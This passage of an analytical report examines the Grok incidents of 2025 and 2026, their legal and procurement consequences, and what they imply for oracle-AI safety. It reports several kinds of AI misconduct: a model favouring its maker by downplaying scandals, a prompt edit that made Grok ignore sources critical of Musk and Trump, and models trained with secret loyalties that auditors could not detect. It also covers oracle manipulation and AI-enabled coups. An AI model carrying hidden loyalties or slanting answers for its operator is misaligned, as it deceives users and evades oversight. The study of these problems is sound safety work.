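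In May the prosecutor, Beccuau (2026), announced a judicial investigation into nine alleged offences, including the denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that this puts investigating judges in charge. Beccuau asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This step comes before any trial and does not imply guilt.

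The French judges may be best placed to learn how Grok came to write an extremist reply, because the prosecutor's office has said it will analyse how the bot works. But their case concerns the French reply, so they could question the company's staff about the bot's controls without asking who changed the prompt in May 2025.

### Government customers

The General Services Administration, which buys services for the American government, had arranged to give its own employees access to Grok, but reportedly cancelled the arrangement after the July posts. Under a later, separate agreement with the same agency, all federal departments can use Grok for unclassified work until 20 March 2027 for 42 cents.

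On 14 July 2025, six days after switching off the bot, xAI announced "Grok for Government" and a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Algemeiner's *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (2025) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts too. The Pentagon was evidently buying from most of the leading American developers, so the award suggests that the July posts did not disqualify xAI, not that officials approved of Grok's behaviour.

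On 12 January 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on both classified and unclassified military networks. He said the department's AI would operate "without ideological constraints" and not be "woke". Court filings in June revealed that the military had used a government version of Grok in Maven, a targeting system, during the war with Iran. Maven helped the military fire more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, though that figure does not show what Grok contributed. In August the Pentagon added Grok to the AI platform it offers its staff.

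The July failure may matter less to these decisions because the government does not use the @grok bot. A private version need not read hostile threads on X, and xAI said that the July update affected only the bot. The May failure is more relevant, because someone at the company bypassed its review of prompt changes. A customer that relies on Grok for military work needs to know whether the company also controls who can edit the instructions for that customer's version. The Pentagon may have checked this privately.

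By mid-2026 the US government was defending xAI in court. According to Bode and Masnick, when civil rights groups sued to stop the company from running gas turbines at a data centre, the Justice Department argued that the suit threatened AI that "supports the Department of War's military operations".

### What the company would have to report

An incident report required by law would be more useful than a voluntary post on X, because officials could ask further questions and penalise false answers. Only one of the three main laws, the Digital Services Act, already applied in May and July 2025. It requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X must also send the European Commission a separate assessment before it deploys any feature with a critical impact on those risks, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services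 Act* (2026).

These duties fit the launch of the bot better than a later edit to its instructions. A few new lines in a prompt are unlikely to count as a new feature. Even if they did, the duty depends on the company knowing that it is about to make a significant change. In May someone bypassed the company's review, and in July its engineers did not realise that the update would alter the bot's instructions. X could describe weak control over prompts as a risk in its annual report, but the law does not require it to report each bad edit.

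The EU's AI Act comes closer. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

It is debatable whether antisemitic posts would meet the last condition. Praise for Hitler and calls for violence threaten the rights of Jewish users. But the definition requires the breach of a legal obligation, and the EU's main rules on hate speech require member states to criminalise it without placing a duty directly on chatbot developers. xAI could also repeat its claim that the July fault was "independent of the underlying language model", and argue that a duty on model developers did not apply. The May 2025 posts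 would be even harder to fit into the definition, since most of them raised a false claim and then questioned it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. One kind of incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or modification of them, that results in death or injury. xAI also called the May change an "unauthorized modification", but someone had modified the prompt rather than the weights, and nobody was physically hurt. The law's other categories concern catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe.

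| Law | What triggers a report | The May and July changes |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The annual deadline, or a planned feature with a critical impact | No duty to report either change as an incident |
| AI Act | A serious incident | July arguable, May unlikely |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Neither |

The draft American contract clause of June 2026 would fit better, because it covers changes that make answers more biased or weaken safeguards. But it would apply to what a contractor sells to the government, so it might not cover a failure confined to the public bot.

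### The effect on the company's incentives

The company had reasons to avoid a repeat of the July posts. It temporarily lost a customer, had to answer questions in Brussels and received weeks of bad publicity. The French case could do far more damage, particularly to Musk personally, and the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But these penalties are uncertain and slow, whereas the company received the Pentagon contract within a week of the July posts.

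Pressure worked faster in the images scandal. X restricted the image tool within about three weeks, after an outcry in many countries over pictures, some of them plainly illegal. Regulators have a harder time acting on political slant and hateful replies, because laws differ between countries and much of this speech is legal in the United States. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce its rules in a case about child abuse images, it has little chance of enforcing them against more disputed harms.

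American support also weakens the threat from Europe. When the Justice Department intervened over the fine, as Cook and Chan reported, the US government was using Grok in its military systems. X can reasonably expect help from Washington if the Commission fines it over Grok.

These responses gave the company little reason to explain its failures. Within a week of Grok's July 2025 posts, xAI published the instructions it blamed for them, although no law required it to, and critics used those instructions to find flaws in its account. When Grok retracted the Auschwitz reply four months later, X offered no explanation, and no authority is known to have penalised it for this.

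## What the incidents imply for the claim that AI assistants have been safe in use

The posts that brought Grok to the attention of senators and prosecutors were few compared with everything that AI assistants write. In April 2025 ChatGPT alone had 500 million users a week, and by late August the @grok bot was receiving about a million requests a day. One argument that such systems are safe relies on this volume. Assistants have answered an enormous number of questions, and the serious harms that people have traced to their answers are rare by comparison. "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, therefore seems much safer than the theorists who wrote about it feared.

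Those fears are older than today's chatbots. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper, considered how people might control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, if it were more intelligent than they are. It found that even an AI this limited would be hard to make safe. One worry was that an oracle would choose its answers to manipulate its readers.

The argument from volume assumes that people would have noticed most of the serious harm, that each good answer is a separate piece of evidence, and that the future will resemble the past, including in what companies want their assistants to say. The Grok incidents hardly affect the number of good answers, but they give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

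### Reasons for reassurance

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought there was good news in the "MechaHitler" posts because they appeared publicly, where anyone could find and study them. In a comment that thezvi reproduced, he called Grok "in some ways the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet". Usually only one person sees a terrible answer from a private chatbot, but thousands of people could compare the @grok bot's replies, and xAI switched the bot off the same day.

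thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, also found some comfort in the episode. The newsletter concluded that the failure had caused "minimal harm", since xAI had dealt with it quickly and the posts were too extreme to persuade many people. It might even do some good, as a clear example for those who had not taken AI failures seriously. thezvi also accepted that people had picked out the worst replies and partly engineered them. Users have unlimited attempts to make a chatbot say something outrageous, so some will succeed with any assistant that makes mistakes.

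thezvi reached this verdict on 9 July, the day after the worst posts, and nobody seems to have measured since then whether they changed anyone's opinions. The verdict is also mainly about lasting damage to public debate. It gives little weight to the people the bot abused, such as Will Stancil, the subject of its rape fantasies.

It is also reassuring that Grok does not appear to have been pursuing a goal of its own. Its behaviour changed when xAI changed its instructions and stopped when xAI switched Grok off. A system trying to mislead people over the long term would have had good reason to behave normally while they were watching. Grok's surviving replies from May were also poor propaganda, since in most of them it questioned the claim it had raised.

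But Critch's point applies only to a bot that answers in public. Strangers cannot supervise conversations in the private Grok app, or in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Even on X, they could see the replies but not the instructions behind them, and many of the replies soon disappeared.

### One fault in many replies

The number of good answers can be misleading. Suppose an assistant posts a million replies a day for 100 days, and 10,000 of the 100 million are bad. The bad replies could have many unrelated causes and be spread evenly over the period, or they could all come from one faulty instruction that made 1 per cent of replies go wrong on a single day.

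| | Unrelated causes | One faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies over 100 days | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average rate | 0.01 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Bad replies on a typical day | About 100 | None |
| Bad replies on the worst day | About 125 | 10,000 |

The two cases have the same average but different risks. If the bad day falls just before an election or during a riot, thousands of people could receive the same false claim when it matters most. Someone who doubts the answer and asks again may get the same one, and strangers who compare answers may take their agreement as confirmation.

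The two cases also differ in what a good record can prove. Imagine that the first 30 days pass without a single bad reply. If every reply were an independent test, 30 million good ones would be strong evidence that fewer than one in ten million goes wrong. But suppose instead that a faulty instruction has a 1 per cent chance of arriving on any given day. The chance of 30 good days in a row is then

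0.99^30 ≈ 74 per cent

so an assistant with this weakness would usually have a perfect record after a month.

For faults of this kind, each change an operator makes counts as one trial, and so does each operator. The update of 7 July 2025 was one trial, however many replies the bot wrote in the next 16 hours. If 50 changes produced no serious fault, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent per change, at the 95 per cent confidence level. xAI had three known failures involving Grok's instructions between February and July 2025, but nobody outside the company knows how many changes it made, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

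The number of operators is much smaller still. Billions of good answers from a handful of companies are evidence about those companies, with the owners and controls they had at the time. They are weak evidence about a new company, or about an existing one after its owner decides that its chatbot is too "woke". The newsletter thezvi likewise treated the incidents as evidence about xAI in particular. It argued that the company's record should affect what people trust Grok to do, and doubted whether Grok could be relied on to write secure code.

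A shared cause makes repair easier once someone notices the fault. xAI could stop the bad replies everywhere by changing or switching off one system, whereas 10,000 unrelated mistakes might need thousands of separate corrections.

### Changes that nobody would notice

People noticed the May fault because Grok's replies were absurdly irrelevant. Platformer observed that this almost guaranteed that the attempt to influence users would backfire, and expected later attempts to be subtler and more personal. If the altered prompt had affected only questions about South Africa, Grok would not have replied to a baseball podcast with a paragraph on farm attacks. People who asked about those attacks would have read that the truth was disputed, which sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that Grok had called the claim a lie in March.

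The AI Futures Project thought February's instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump could have been more sinister than the "comical" replies about South Africa. It pointed out that an idea suppressed by Google was at a severe disadvantage until people became wary of relying on one company for information. An assistant could also argue for an alternative to an idea it suppressed.

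Users would find it hard to recognise such a change because companies alter their assistants all the time, often without telling anyone. Platformer cites a May 2025 Google update that made Gemini better at programming but, according to some early testers, worse at other tasks. Drew Breunig read the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude and found many small fixes. One added the fact that Trump was president, because the model's training data ended before he took office. Most such changes are harmless, but they make it normal for an assistant's answers to shift without explanation.

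*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) provides the best evidence that a real slant can go unnoticed. Finke and Casper tested whether models play down scandals involving the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models made by those companies to discuss them, using 25 differently worded requests. Other models then rated how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

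A simple comparison of the ratings would be unfair, because some stories are worse than others and some models are more positive about everything. Finke and Casper therefore used a statistical model that separates these influences:

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

Y is the rating of an answer and μ is the overall average. The next four terms allow for the model that answered, the news story, the model that rated the answer, and the wording of the request. The term χ is +½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it is about another company, so θ measures how much more favourable a model's answers are to its maker than to other companies. The last term, ε, is the variation left unexplained. A θ of 1 would mean a model's answers were completely favourable to its maker and completely unfavourable to every other company.

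The xAI models had the largest bias, with a θ of 0.148, compared with 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Finke and Casper found no clear bias in the models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

In one of the most extreme answers, Grok 4.3 discussed an article about Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions. When asked how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI, it answered that no change was needed and called the habit "a transient reasoning quirk". A user who read only this answer could not tell that the model tended to be harsher on other companies. Finke and Casper could detect the pattern only by comparing thousands of answers.

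The study does not show that the answers were false or harmed anyone, and it does not identify the cause of the bias. A company could train its model to defend the company, or produce the bias accidentally by training on its employees' writing, or the model could develop the bias by itself. The newest models of the four biased companies were the least biased, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them, for instance by showing them invented documents. Finke and Casper tested the models through a service for software developers, so the results may not apply to the @grok bot.

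Even with these limits, the study is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that nothing is wrong. There is similar doubt about the unexplained April 2025 change in Grok's answers about misinformation.

### What oracle designs assume

Theorists of oracle AI mainly tried to protect an oracle's operators from the oracle. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the system is extremely intelligent and wants to escape the computer that confines it, and that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it. The paper proposes two designs that would remain safe even then.

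Their "counterfactual oracle" learns only from answers that nobody reads. Suppose that someone asks it to predict a company's share price. Usually, the system shuts down without a reward and people then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer, waits for the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the machine hides the answer and 0 if people read it, and S is a score that is highest when the answer o matches the expected value of F, the share price. The oracle gains nothing from manipulating its readers, because it can earn a reward only when it has none.

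This design could guard against a scheming AI, but it would not protect readers from a dishonest operator. Whoever controls the scoring could train an oracle to call farm murders in South Africa genocide by rewarding that answer, and the oracle would still have no incentive to try to escape.

The other design is a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can only choose from a short list of answers or send very short messages. In one example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that messages of up to five bits, enough to choose between 32 answers, are safe. Grok's replies can run to hundreds of characters. But even if Grok were limited to one word, an operator-level change like the one in May could still mislead users by making it answer a false "yes" to "@grok is this true?"

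A further difficulty is that public answers can change the outcomes they predict. To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers reacted to its forecasts. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The network became almost perfect at predicting profits for the case where nobody read its forecasts, but its predictions were still wrong when people did read them.

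The @grok bot has a similar problem because it posts on a public network, where people discuss its answers and Grok can later retrieve them, as happened when users asked Grok 4 for its surname. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so their low-bandwidth oracle must optimise only for its next answer. The bot's replies within a thread built on each other even though it was not planning several replies ahead.

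The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether the theorists were right to fear that a question-answering AI would scheme to manipulate people. The good record of ordinary assistants is weak evidence too, because Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed a far more capable system. The incidents do show that an AI that isn't trying to manipulate anyone can still mislead the public if someone changes its instructions.

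The journalist Max Read, quoted in Platformer, saw an advantage in people learning that someone controls Grok. He argued that an AI that seems to work by magic has a "spooky persuasive power", but that people can be as suspicious of an AI that someone controls as they are of a newspaper. That would help only if they stopped treating Grok as a neutral referee.

### A failure of alignment or of management

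Commentators disagreed about whether Grok's July posts were a failure of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. James Medlock, who comments on X, argued that the posts were a success for alignment "given Elon's posts", because they openly reflected the views of Grok's owner, Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, called this too cynical. In his view, Musk neither wanted nor benefited from a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler".

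Yudkowsky is more persuasive on this point, because there is no evidence that Musk wanted the posts. But Medlock's remark raises a fair question about whose intentions count. If Grok had only become more conservative, as Musk wanted, it would have been well aligned with its owner but not with users who expected neutral answers.

Yudkowsky saw the episode as an extraordinary technical failure. He wrote that if someone had predicted in 2005 that a company would do this by accident, he would have accused them of exaggerating their pessimism. He also mocked "alignment by default", the hope that ordinary training will produce well-behaved AI without special effort, joking that it works if you are not too picky about the kind of alignment you get. He complained that companies train models on huge amounts of unfiltered text to avoid a small extra cost. Musk similarly complained about "garbage" in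 the underlying model.

The alternative explanation for the July posts is a management failure, in which xAI released an update without discovering its effect. The newsletter thezvi combines the two explanations. It called the problem a "skill issue", meaning that xAI could have avoided it with carefully chosen training examples and better testing, but warned that such problems will persist wherever that skill is missing.

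DiResta compares Grok with Google's image generator, whose pictures of Asian Nazi soldiers apparently resulted from an attempt to avoid stereotypes, such as showing only men when someone asked for pictures of lawyers. Both companies seem to have wanted to correct a bias they saw in their models, and both were embarrassed by the results. Management decides whether to make such a correction, but predicting its effects is a technical problem that neither company had solved.

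The May incident was mainly a failure of management, because someone bypassed the company's review and the model roughly followed the text it received. In July, failures of management and of the model probably both mattered, since better controls might have stopped the update and a more robust model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler.

A management failure weakens the argument from past safety at least as much as a technical failure would, though it may sound less alarming because a better-run company could avoid it. It means that an assistant's safety depends on the conduct of whoever runs it, which can change much faster than the technology.

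### Hidden loyalty to a person or company

In April 2025, the month before the "white genocide" replies, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They warned that a company's leaders, or someone else with access, could build a secret loyalty to themselves into AI systems that governments and armies would later trust.

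*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific person or organisation, and users, auditors and other affected people do not know about this. The model might act on the loyalty only after receiving a particular password, or look for opportunities in every conversation. It might give one fixed response or work out how best to serve those interests.

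The Grok incidents fit this definition to different degrees:

| Episode | Who stood to benefit | Was that the intention? | How hidden was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, sources about misinformation | Musk and Trump | Apparently yes, by an employee | Hidden until users extracted the prompt |
| May 2025, "white genocide" | Unclear | Unknown | The wording was hidden, the effect was obvious |
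| July 2025, praise for Hitler | Nobody obvious | No, by xAI's account | The instructions were hidden, the effect was obvious |
| July 2025, searches for Musk's views | Musk | No, by xAI's account | Users could see the searches |

The little-known February instruction is therefore a better example than either the May or the July episode. But it was a line in a prompt, which xAI could delete in moments, and it did not require the model to have any lasting loyalty.

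The research agenda uses Grok 4's searches for Musk's views as an illustration, while acknowledging xAI's explanation that they were unintended. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) also mentions a model that consulted one individual's views, and its shorter definition of a secret loyalty does not require intention. The searches look like a secret loyalty under that definition, although "secret" fits poorly because they were visible. A definition that required intention would class them as an accident that resembles a secret loyalty.

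The evidence that someone could build a real secret loyalty into a model comes from experiments. The agenda describes how Lamerton and Roger trained open Qwen models to favour a chosen person or organisation under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access who could only talk to the models could not tell them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. These were narrow loyalties in open models, so it is still unclear whether anyone could hide a broader one in a leading commercial system.

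*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives several reasons for optimism. A badly trained loyalty may be easier to detect. Training Claude to quietly favour Kim Jong Un, for example, might also teach it to support dictators in general, which people would notice. The list of people to check for is also short, perhaps 25 political and company leaders, or up to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training. And a loyalty planted in one company's model is unlikely to exist in another's, so users can compare the models' answers.

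The May incident supports some of this. The instruction, whatever it said, visibly affected Grok's answers, and a rival chatbot would have answered the baseball question without mentioning South Africa. Finke and Casper also found their much subtler bias by comparing companies. But the essay itself cites two experiments in which a planted loyalty did not affect other behaviour. According to the essay, one company will also probably pull far ahead of the others, leaving no equally capable model for comparison.

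Its other argument is that investigators need to catch each culprit only once, because the company can then dismiss that person or the authorities can prosecute. This is least convincing for company leaders and governments, the essay's main concern, since an owner is unlikely to dismiss himself. Even for ordinary employees, the deterrent works only if companies identify the people responsible, which xAI has not publicly done for the May 2025 change.
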